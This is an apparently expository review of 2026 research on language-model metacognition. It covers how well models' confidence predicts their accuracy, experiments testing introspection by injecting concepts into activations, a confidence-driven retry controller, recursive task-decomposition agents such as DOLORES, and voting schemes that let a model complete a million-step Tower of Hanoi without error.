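On a stranger task, models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models had to match written answers to their writers' ages. Claude Fable 5's confidence correlated at only 0.12 with being right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 gave nearly the same score every time, about 88 out of 100, so its scores could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. This is only one unusual task, but it raises the possibility that confidence is informative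 only on familiar kinds of question.

### What models learn when they learn to predict their accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models, all small enough to run on one graphics processor, to predict how likely they were to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The questions covered medicine, other academic subjects and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering, and answered without writing out any reasoning, so in most cases they either knew the answer or didn't. The researchers kept whole topics, such as ophthalmology, out of the training data and used them for testing.

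Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). After training, the correlation on the held-out topics averaged 0.73. Part of the gain may come from a change in method, because the untrained models gave their confidence in words, while the researchers read the trained models' confidence from their internal activity. The training also left the models unable to answer questions, so each trained copy was predicting the performance of the original model.

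To find out what the models had learned, Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Output consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, wherever they fall:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M, with H = −Σ p ln p

Here M is the number of options, p is the probability of each one, and H is the entropy, which is highest when all options are equally likely. Consistency ranges from 0 for a model that picks at random to 1 for a model that always picks the same option.

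Suppose a model is choosing the capital of Australia and gives Sydney a 97% probability and Canberra, Melbourne and Perth 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01. If the probabilities for Sydney and Canberra were swapped, its accuracy would be 0.97, but its consistency would still be 0.88. A model that judged its answers by their consistency would be equally confident in both cases.

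On the medical questions, the models mostly judged themselves this way. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of a blind guess, although it did worse than that on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong option. On arithmetic the pattern reversed, with correlations of 0.84 for consistency and 0.99 for accuracy.

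The difference seems to come from how closely the test questions resembled the training data. The arithmetic models trained on easy sums and on medium and hard multiplication, and the test used easy multiplication. An ophthalmology question has much less in common with the medical topics in the training data. When the researchers gave the arithmetic models questions on medicine and other subjects, the models' confidence again followed consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

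Yax and colleagues compare the consistency signal to first-person knowledge and the accuracy signal to third-person knowledge. Consistency is a property of the model's own state, so the model can detect it for any question. The accuracy signal is more like what an outside observer would learn by watching the model get long multiplications wrong, and it is little help in other subjects. The models learned the consistency signal early in training and the accuracy signal later.

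So the part of monitoring that generalised to new subjects can't detect confident mistakes. Proust describes a similar weakness in human confidence. It is unclear whether this limit is as strict for larger models that reason before answering. A model that writes out its working can sometimes catch an error by putting its answer back into the problem. This check works for equations but not for facts such as the capital of Australia.

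Recent models also seem to have little third-person knowledge of themselves. In some quick tests for *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the usual background instructions that contain the answer. They identified their family but not their version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own general ability. The models barely changed their estimates when Variengien let them test themselves with web access and code, and most of the changes came from working out when their training data ended. Training on a huge number of difficult tasks had apparently taught them little about how well they do on such tasks.

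### Whether models can observe their own states

Consistency is a very simple fact about a model's state, but some researchers make the larger claim that models can introspect, meaning that they can observe and report on what is happening inside them. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about introspection even in people, and some consider it an elaborate illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026).

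Asking a model about its inner states isn't a good test of whether it can detect them, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised a method called concept injection to avoid this problem. To make a pattern for "all capitals", for example, he recorded a model's internal activity as it read text in capitals and subtracted its activity on a comparison text. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, in which he told the model that researchers might insert "thoughts" and asked whether it noticed any.

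*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a trial in which Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an inserted thought that seemed to be about loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred this. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time when the insertion was at the best place and strength, and other models did so less often. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

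Another experiment tested a more natural use of introspection. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and the model then described it as an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into the model's activity just before that reply, the model described the word as intentional. The model apparently used its earlier activity to judge whether the word was intentional, but a simpler process that only checked whether the word fitted that activity would give the same result.

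Lindsey requires a model's report of its own state to be accurate and to depend on that state, but not through the model reading its own output. He also requires the model to represent the state as its own, registering something like "I am having a thought about love" instead of just saying "love". He says his experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. The first is privileged access: the model's report must draw on something that the input alone doesn't supply. The second is second-order computation: the model must represent something about its own representations. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the model's activity is unusually strong. The rule would reliably detect insertions into the activations, but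 it wouldn't monitor the model's thoughts.

Singh and colleagues first re-examined experiments in which models had learned from in-context examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label. These experiments therefore don't show that the models have privileged access to their own activity.

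Concept injection meets the first condition, because the inserted concept appears nowhere in the input. Singh and colleagues questioned what the models were detecting and added trials in which they inserted no concept but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with one. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, two open-weight models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an inserted thought in these trials too. When asked to choose between an inserted thought, a manipulated prompt and no interference, Llama did about as well as chance and mostly chose the inserted thought, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may only be noticing that something is odd.

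This evidence weakens the case for introspection but doesn't refute it. A model could observe its own unusual state and still guess the cause wrongly, as a dizzy person may not know whether the cause is heat or something she ate. Singh and colleagues accept this, and conclude only that success in Lindsey's test doesn't establish introspection. They also couldn't insert concepts into Claude, because only Anthropic can access its internal activity.

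Other experiments with open models give different results on how much the models detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that large open models can tell that something was inserted but make up what it was. Kulveit (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found evidence of more detection in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The model denied the insertions when asked, but its internal activity contained a clear signal of them that faded in the final layers. Giving it accurate information about how introspection might work in an AI raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% and its false alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points. The signal also carried some information about which of nine concepts had been inserted, which a general sign of abnormal activity wouldn't explain.

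*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of this work and repeats the experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors account for much of what looks like introspection. The models that most plausibly have a real ability to introspect can be examined only by their developers, so he thinks it is up to those developers to show that their models are different.

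*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, gives a definition that is more practical for someone deciding whether to trust an answer. A process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether models can introspect in this sense. A model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

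A system that decides when to try again needs a score that tends to be higher when the answer is right, but it doesn't need introspection in any of these senses.

### Early attempts at self-correction

The first methods for acting on a model's self-assessment used written criticism instead of a score. In Self-Refine (2023), a model criticises its answer, revises it, and can repeat both steps. In Reflexion (2023), a model gets feedback on a failed attempt, writes notes on what to learn from it, and reads them before trying again.

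Reflexion uses feedback from the task, such as a program failing its tests, while a model that reviews its own argument has only the judgement that produced the argument. Another group reported in 2023 that models asked to review their reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve their answers, and sometimes replaced right ones with wrong ones.

Later models were better at using their confidence. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes tests in which recent models based decisions on how sure they were. How well they did this depended on whether a question called for facts or reasoning and whether it was multiple-choice.

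### A controller that runs on confidence scores

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their confidence from 0 to 1 before and after solving each of 100 problems. Most models were right more often when they were more confident. But the models didn't consistently write longer reasoning for problems they were less sure about. Anthropic's models often wrote less when they were confident, while several open-weight models wrote more.

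This isn't necessarily bad control. By the logic of the value of computation, a model with no idea how to solve a problem gains little from thinking longer about it. Still, the scores contained information that the models weren't using reliably, so Cao and colleagues wrote a program to use it for them. They based it on Nelson and Narens's scheme of monitoring and control. The model supplies the monitoring, and the program supplies the control:

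1. The model reads the problem and gives a score for how likely it is to know the answer, with a short reason. The prompt forbids it to start solving.
2. The model solves the problem, then scores its confidence in the answer and gives a reason.
3. A decision rule combines the two scores and either accepts the answer or orders another attempt.
4. In a new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, their scores and the reasons for its doubts, but not its earlier reasoning. The prompt tells it to try a different approach.
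5. If there were several attempts, a fresh copy of the model reads them in random order, with their reasoning but without their scores, and picks one. The program returns that answer word for word.

The rule in the third step is a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points with a boundary. Each of the 100 problems is a point positioned by its two scores, and the two groups are the problems the model solved and those it didn't. The rule then turns a new pair of scores into an estimated chance that the model is right. Each model gets its own rule because a score of 0.8 means something different from one model to another. None of the 100 problems appears in the later tests.

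Cao and colleagues borrow two terms from memory research and change their meaning. Their "feeling of knowing" is the score before solving, which is closer to a judgement of solvability. Their "judgement of learning" is the score after solving, which psychologists would call final confidence.

### One question, step by step

The question and scores in this example are invented. A night train leaves at 23:30 and arrives at 01:15 local time in a city where the clocks are an hour ahead. How long is the journey? Suppose the rule accepts an answer when its estimated chance of being right is at least 70%.

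| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Score before solving | The question | 0.8, "a routine timetable problem" |
| First attempt | The question and the first score | 1 hour 45 minutes; confidence 0.5, "the time difference may matter" |
| Decision rule | 0.8 and 0.5 | 55% chance of being right, so try again |
| Second attempt | The question, the first score, the first answer, its confidence and the stated doubt | 45 minutes, after converting both times to the first city's clock; confidence 0.9 |
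| Decision rule | 0.8 and 0.9 | 85% chance of being right, so stop |
| Selection | The question and both attempts with their reasoning | The second attempt, because the first subtracted times from different clocks |

The doubt about the time difference was useful because it gave the model something specific to check on its second attempt. Hiding the first attempt's working made the model less likely to repeat the same subtraction.

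The final stage leaves out the scores because they are little help in identifying the best attempt. In Cao and colleagues' data, confidence varied more than five times as much between problems as between attempts at the same problem. The selecting model has to choose an existing attempt because, when it was allowed to write its own answer, it often gave one that none of the attempts contained.

If the model had given its first answer a confidence of 0.9, the rule would have accepted it, and the system would have returned 1 hour 45 minutes.

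### What the controller gained

Cao and colleagues tested the controller with a fixed model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,859 questions from three collections covering expert-level science and mathematics, programming, and problems with images. They compared it with four other ways of using extra computation, including the following three. "Budget forcing" makes the model continue reasoning when it tries to stop. "Scoring four attempts" has a separate model grade independent attempts and keeps the best. "Reading four attempts" gives the attempts to a language model, which writes the final answer.

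| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Scoring four attempts | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Budget forcing | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Self-Refine | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Reading four attempts | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Confidence-driven controller | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The controller did better than the strongest alternative at a little over half the cost. Self-Refine is better value on a small budget, because it gains about four points for an extra 16 cents a question, while the controller gains 8.6 points for an extra 49 cents. Self-Refine's gain also shows that a 2026 model can improve its answers by criticising them, at least on average.

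Accuracy rose on all three collections, from 48.0% to 60.0% in science and mathematics, from 74.3% to 84.3% in programming, and from 36.1% to 41.1% on image problems. The gain in programming came almost entirely from the hard problems, where accuracy rose from 55.0% to 74.6%. On the easy ones it fell from 95.4% to 94.7%.

Cao and colleagues also report that the controller lifted Sonnet 4.6 above every model on the three public leaderboards. Those rankings date from April 2026, and stronger models have come out since. The rankings were incomplete even then, since Sonnet 4.6 beat the leader on the image problems, GPT-5 mini, by eight points with a single attempt.

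### How much the confidence scores contributed

The controller combines several ideas, some unrelated to confidence. To separate their effects, Cao and colleagues changed one part at a time on a sample of 100 questions.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 44.0% |
| Full controller | 47.0% |
| Tries again at random, with the same average number of attempts | 45.7% |
| Uses only the score after solving | 45.0% |
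| Uses only the score before solving | 42.0% |
| Picks the attempt with the highest confidence | 44.0% |
| Shows each new attempt the full earlier reasoning | 40.0% |
| Always makes four attempts and returns the last | 40.0% |

Cao and colleagues take these results to show that the gain doesn't come simply from more attempts. But the full controller beat random retries by only 1.3 points, and the uncertainty range for its score is 37% to 57%. With only 100 questions, none of these differences is reliable. The controller gained 3 points on the sample, compared with 8.6 on the full set, so we can't tell from the sample where most of the gain came from. A comparison with random retries on all 1,859 questions would be much more informative.

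There is better evidence that the scores helped the program decide when to stop. The first attempts that the controller accepted were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when the program stopped at random. Knowing when to stop on easy questions saves money that the program can spend on others.

The gains also came on questions where the model was less confident. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% where the model's initial confidence was low and from 36% to 55% where it was middling, but went from 67% to 64% where it was high. About a third of the high-confidence answers were wrong, and the controller did not improve accuracy on those questions. This is what Yax and colleagues' results would suggest, since a confident mistake does not prompt a controller to recheck the answer.

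Sonnet 4.6 was also an unusually suitable model. Of the nine models Cao and colleagues tested, it was the only one whose scores passed every check of calibration and of how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. Most of the others ranked their answers reasonably well but were badly calibrated. The fitted rule can correct poor calibration, and for the open-weight model GPT-OSS it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.41 to 0.06. It helps much less when the scores barely distinguish right from wrong, as with Gemma 4. Cao and colleagues reported full results only for Sonnet 4.6, so it is unknown how much models that judge their answers less well would gain.

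### Better use of ability, or wider generalisation

The controller never changes the model's weights, and most of its gain comes from returning right answers the model could already produce. When Sonnet 4.6 made four independent attempts at every question, at least one was right 60.5% of the time, which is higher than the controller's final accuracy. The difficulty was knowing which attempt to return. The controller's retries slightly raised the share of questions with at least one right attempt, to 62.2%, with fewer attempts on average. The model may have needed its own stated doubts to find those extra answers.

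This resembles the hint in Gick and Holyoak's experiment, which helped students use a story they already remembered. But that hint pointed to the relevant knowledge, whereas the controller only signals that something is probably wrong and passes on the model's own guess about what the problem is.

The decision rule generalises modestly. Cao and colleagues fitted one rule for Sonnet 4.6 and used it on all three collections without adjusting it. However, the 100 problems used to fit the rule already included text, code and images, so it was tested only on new problems of familiar kinds. A harder test would be to fit the rule on text and code alone, then apply it to images or to a subject in which the model is often consistently wrong. Yax and colleagues' results give a reason to expect the rule to do worse there, because their small models' confidence followed the consistency of their answers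 on problems far from the training data. On a subject where the model is often consistently wrong, the controller would tend to accept the mistakes that the model makes every time and use its extra attempts on questions where the model's answers vary.

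## Agents that break a task into parts recursively

Asking a model to try again doesn't help much when a problem is too long for any single attempt. Another approach splits the problem, gives each part to a separate model call, and combines the answers. Scaffolds differ in how much of the split the programmer decides before seeing the task.

### What programmers fix in advance

*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition*, the University of Washington study that treats modelling a task as turning it into code, compares its agent with four widely used designs.

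| Design | What happens | What the programmer has fixed |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model writes a thought, uses a tool such as a search, reads the result and repeats | A single chain of steps, all in one growing prompt |
| CodeAct | The same loop, but each action is a piece of Python code | The same chain, though one action can combine several tools |
| Manager and searchers | One model hands out questions to searching agents and writes the answer from their reports | Two layers, and a split into separate searches |
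| Recursive language model | The model writes code that cuts up a long text and calls a model on the pieces | A split of the input into pieces |

Each design suits some tasks. If the traveller wants the cheapest hotel near a station in any of ten towns, a manager can send out ten searchers and compare their reports. A ReAct agent searches the towns in turn, and by the tenth its prompt is full of listings from the other nine. If she instead wants the oldest hotel in the birthplace of the architect who designed the station, ten searchers don't help, because each search depends on the answer to the one before. A ReAct agent follows such a chain easily. The Washington researchers argue that agents with a fixed pattern fail when a task calls for a different one.

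### Keeping a long text out of the prompt

Of the four designs, the recursive language model leaves the most to the model. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, designed it for very long inputs. A model can only read a prompt up to a certain length, and its answers get worse as the prompt grows, even well below that limit. Their scaffold therefore keeps the input out of the prompt:

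1. The scaffold stores the user's text as a variable in a running Python session. The model sees only the text's length, its opening and instructions for reading the rest.
2. The model writes code that inspects the text, cuts it up and calls a language model on the pieces, in a loop if there are many.
3. The session stores the results in variables. The model sees only the beginning of whatever the code prints.
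4. The model writes more code until it has a final answer.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this kind of recursion as a stack of separate contexts. Each subproblem adds a new context to the top. The running copy of the model reads only that context and passes only its answer back to the one below.

The method works very well on some tasks. Each question in the OOLONG-Pairs test requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on it unaided and 58.0 as a recursive language model. When the copies could call further copies, up to three levels deep, the score rose to 76.0. On another test, each question came with 6 to 11 million tokens of documents, over twenty times what fits in GPT-5's prompt. The recursive model scored 91.3, a version that couldn't call other models scored 88.0, and OpenCode, an ordinary coding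 agent, scored 94.0 with the documents in a file. Most of the benefit on that test therefore came from keeping the text out of the prompt, and very little from recursion.

Deeper recursion can also lower scores. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, scored 48.0 on the simpler OOLONG test with one level of calls and 26.0 with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in its code, which spread through the nested calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated some of the experiments with newer open-weight models. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on OOLONG unaided, 60.0 with one level and 55.0 with two. DeepSeek v3.2 went from 0 to 42.1 with one level, but part of that gain may have nothing to do with decomposition. Wang notes that the unaided model had found the answers in an early run and lost credit for writing long explanations instead of using the required format. Wang's figures are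 rough because each condition had only 20 questions, each run once.

### How DOLORES plans and runs a task

The Washington researchers wanted an agent that could choose a different structure for each task. They built DOLORES (Deep Layered Reasoning Scaffold), in which a language model writes a short program for the task it has just received. The program can contain three kinds of step. Ordinary Python does anything with exact rules, such as counting. A call to a language model does anything that needs background knowledge or judgement. A call to DOLORES itself handles anything still too complicated for one step. In plain notation:

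DOLORES(task) = run(plan(task))

plan(task) = LLM("Break this task into a small program that may use Python, LLM and DOLORES. Here are some examples: …")

The definition is recursive because a plan can include DOLORES(smaller task), which the agent then plans and runs in the same way. The process ends when no plan contains another call to DOLORES. The definition doesn't guarantee this, but it happened in practice. Across 14,148 runs, the deepest call was about three levels down on average. Only 12 runs went beyond ten levels, and all of them finished.

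The model also alternates between planning and running code. It writes a few lines, sees the result and then writes the next few, so it can change its plan when a search finds nothing.

The study's main example, which uses invented data, is the question of which volleyball court in the "City by the Bay" has had the most tournament matches end in a tie-break.

| Step | What does the work | Result |
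|---|---|---|
| Identify the city | A language model call | San Francisco |
| List its volleyball courts | A call to DOLORES | Four courts |
| Find the match scores for each court | A call to DOLORES, which has a language model write a search query, runs the search, and has a language model turn the results into a list | Lists such as 3-2, 3-0, 3-1 |
| Count each court's tie-breaks | A call to DOLORES, which uses Python to count scores of 3-2 or 2-3 | 14, 8, 5 and 11 |
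| Pick the highest count | Python | East Beach, with 14 |

The language model never has to hold all the matches in its prompt or count anything. Combining the results is easy because the counts are stored in a Python variable, and picking the largest is a single exact operation.

However, a person wrote the example, so it doesn't show a model inventing a plan. The researchers talked through how they would answer the question, translated their reasoning into code, and put the code into the prompt as an example. For each of the four tests in the study, they made up two or three typical tasks and wrote five to ten examples in this way. The examples have labels, such as "lookup" and "formal", and each call to DOLORES specifies a label that determines which examples the new copy sees.

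In one recorded example, the systems had to work out what percentage of all dice rolls in transcripts of a role-playing game were fours. The recursive language model searched the text for the digit 4 and answered 8%. DOLORES cut the transcripts into eight episodes, had a separate copy of itself count the rolls in each, and added up the counts. It found 26 fours in 1,188 rolls and gave the correct answer of 2%. The researchers chose this example from tasks that DOLORES solved and a rival didn't, so it illustrates how DOLORES can succeed but not how often.

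### How large the gains are

The researchers ran DOLORES and its rivals with three open-weight models on four tests. SynthWorlds and PhantomWiki contain chains of questions about invented worlds, so a model can't answer from memory. DeepSearchQA requires research on the web. Oolong-real, the source of the dice question, has questions about very long transcripts. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* reports that DOLORES did best in 11 of the 12 settings and beat the strongest rival by 24.8% on average. Both figures match its results. The table gives the strongest rival's score out of 100, then DOLORES's score and the relative change.

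| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthWorlds | 26.8 → 30.5 (+14%) | 28.1 → 34.6 (+23%) | 48.0 → 35.9 (−25%) |
| PhantomWiki | 15.3 → 17.2 (+12%) | 25.2 → 36.9 (+46%) | 38.1 → 51.2 (+34%) |
| DeepSearchQA | 14.9 → 16.1 (+8%) | 23.0 → 24.1 (+5%) | 18.4 → 18.7 (+2%) |
| Oolong-real | 6.5 → 7.6 (+17%) | 7.7 → 13.2 (+71%) | 7.9 → 15.1 (+91%) |

The scores are low, so small gains look large as percentages. DOLORES leads by 3.4 points on average and scores above 50 only once. The two largest relative gains both come from Oolong-real, where even the best version scores only about 15%. Leaving that test out lowers the average gain from 24.8% to about 13%. In five of the 11 wins, including all three on DeepSearchQA, the lead is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The gains on PhantomWiki with the two larger models are much more reliable.

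The study also claims that DOLORES with the 8B model (8 billion weights) beat every rival using the 32B model in more than half the settings, but its own results show this in only one of four. The small version beat the larger rivals on SynthWorlds, 30.5 to 28.1. It lost clearly on PhantomWiki and DeepSearchQA, and narrowly on Oolong-real, 7.6 to 7.7.

The comparison may also favour DOLORES on DeepSearchQA and Oolong-real, where it had examples written for those tests and its rivals ran with their default prompts. This difference may explain some of the large gain on Oolong-real, although the same advantage hardly helped on DeepSearchQA. On PhantomWiki, the rivals had ten worked examples from the test's designers, and on SynthWorlds the researchers wrote examples for most of the rivals.

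### What the extra computation bought

DOLORES used 12.9 times as many tokens as its rivals on average, because it made so many calls. Each call was smaller, with 71% fewer reasoning tokens and 76% fewer other tokens, and the researchers think these smaller calls are why it works. In their analysis of 2,166 tasks that DOLORES solved and at least one rival didn't, the rivals' most common failures were giving up too early (78%) and making things up (45%), and some runs did both. For instance, a ReAct agent had to find the friend of someone's daughter-in-law. It found the person's page, saw no entry for a daughter-in-law and returned an empty answer. DOLORES looked up the son, then the son's wife, then her friend.

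To check whether the gains came only from using extra tokens, the researchers used Qwen3-32B to run the strongest competing method on each test with a similar number of tokens. They ran it 3 to 10 times on every question and took the most common answer.

| Test | Strongest rival, one run | Strongest rival, majority vote | DOLORES |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthWorlds | 31.3 | 33.7 | 34.6 |
| PhantomWiki | 26.6 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
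| DeepSearchQA | 15.5 | 15.9 | 24.1 |
| Oolong-real | 7.2 | 7.2 | 13.2 |

Voting barely helped, presumably because a rival that gives up on a question once tends to give up on it every time. On PhantomWiki and Oolong-real, this is good evidence that splitting the work helped in a way that repetition couldn't. On SynthWorlds, though, the lead shrinks to less than a point. The DeepSearchQA comparison is hard to interpret because the same rival scored 23.0 in the main experiment and only 15.5 when the researchers reran it. Majority voting is also a weak use of tokens, and a rival that used as many tokens to check its work or continue after a failed search might have done better.

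### Who does the meta-reasoning

In the most informative experiment, the researchers ran Qwen3-32B in the same scaffold without the human-written examples, and then with a written explanation of the principles in their place. In the explanation, they told the model to use code for exact work, to break tasks down until each part was easy, and to split up the planning too.

| Test | With examples | Without examples | Principles in words | Weakest rival |
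|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthWorlds | 34.5 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 16.9 |
| PhantomWiki | 37.3 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSearchQA | 24.1 | 13.9 | 11.7 | 17.7 |
| Oolong-real | 13.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

Without the examples, DOLORES's scores fell by about 70% on average, and it did worse than every rival on every test. Adding the written principles lowered its scores slightly further. So the ability to write programs that call the agent itself didn't help this model until a person showed it examples of such programs. The researchers conclude that current language models aren't good at structured meta-reasoning and need people to do it for them. They think the model reduces decomposing a task to pattern matching.

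Some of the fall may have happened because the examples also show the model how to call the agent, pass it data and return an answer, so removing them takes away more than advice on decomposition. When Zhang and colleagues varied the examples in GPT-5's prompt on OOLONG, even examples unrelated to the task improved its score and its first attempt at a decomposition. Running DOLORES with examples from unrelated tasks would show how much of the benefit comes from learning the format. The experiment that removed the examples also used only one model, which was far behind the best models of late 2026.

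Stronger models can also choose badly. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems whose parts depend on one another. They ran the model by itself and as a recursive language model, with and without hints on how to decompose the problems. The hints were instructions to have another model list the parts and their dependencies, solve every part whose inputs were ready, check each answer before another part used it, and assemble the final answer by looking up the stored results.

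| GPT-5.2 | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By itself | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| By itself, with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| Recursive | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

When GPT-5.2 decided for itself how to use the recursive scaffold, it did far better than it did without the scaffold on logic and chess, where a program can probably do much of the work. It did far worse on maths and computer science until a person told it how to split the problems. The same advice lowered the overall score of the model without the scaffold, which had nowhere to keep the parts separate. However, the advice raised that model's maths score, which was the best of any setup.

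The people who built these systems did much of the meta-reasoning. In DOLORES they decided which kinds of subtask exist, when to use code instead of a language model, and what a sensible plan looks like for each test. The model then had to recognise which example a new question resembled, adapt that example, and respond to what the searches returned. This is more than a ReAct agent's designer leaves to the model, but less than the participants did in Correa and colleagues' experiments, where they chose their own subgoals on maps that nobody had decomposed for them.

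Because people supply the decompositions, the agent needs new examples for a very different domain. The Washington researchers acknowledge that whoever writes the examples must understand language models and agents as well as the domain. The results show that the agent handles new questions of the types its examples cover. A harder experiment would be to write examples for only three of the four tests and run the agent on the fourth.

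### A million steps without an error

A good decomposition is of little use if the agent makes mistakes carrying it out. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and one mistake ruins the result. It completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tackled this problem using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026)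 gave models an explicit procedure for a version of the puzzle with shuffled labels, and found that their failures fitted a build-up of small random errors better than a breakdown in reasoning.

Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for every move:

1. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It leaves out the rest of the history.
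2. The model gives the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The system discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format, on the theory that these are signs of confusion.
4. It keeps asking until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes.
5. It passes the winning position on to the next call.

If the model is right with probability p on each vote, and all its wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the probability that the right answer wins is

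P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of finishing without an error. For a model that is right 99% of the time:

| Lead needed to win | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real voting) | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 2 votes | 99% | 90% | practically 0 |
| 3 votes | 99.99% | 99.9% | 34% |
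| 4 votes | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99% |

Each extra vote makes a wrong step about 99 times rarer, so the number of votes needed grows very slowly with the length of the task. Voting on whole solutions would not work nearly as well. Two attempts at a thousand-step solution will hardly ever agree on every step, so no solution is likely to get more than one vote.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that doesn't write a long reasoning trace before answering. It made mistakes in roughly one short response in a thousand, so a lead of three votes was enough to settle each step. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Nearly every step was settled within a few votes, though one needed 18 rounds. Discarding suspicious responses seems to have helped, mainly by reducing the number of steps on which the model made a mistake more than once. Responses longer than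 about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time.

This shows that extreme decomposition can make execution very reliable. It doesn't test whether models can find a decomposition, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied one. They instructed the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left that disk alone. They chose this design to separate execution from insight. They also accept that a short program could solve the puzzle, and an agent like DOLORES would presumably write one.

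In a smaller experiment, they also had the models split up the problem. Some calls proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this on each simpler problem. GPT-4.1 mini then multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and got 95% of six-digit multiplications right, far more than it did in a single attempt. This is closer to real meta-reasoning, but schools teach a standard way to split up long multiplication, and the model must have seen it many times in training.

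### When the same step goes wrong every time

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, and a single step where a wrong answer is more common is enough to ruin a long task. If a model is right 40% of the time on some step and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of getting that step right to 23%, and a lead of six cuts it to 8%.

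Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of counters swap places by sliding and jumping. As in the Hanoi experiment, they gave models the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, had an error rate of 8% or less at every step. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Different models struggled with different steps, so a step's difficulty depends at least partly on the model.

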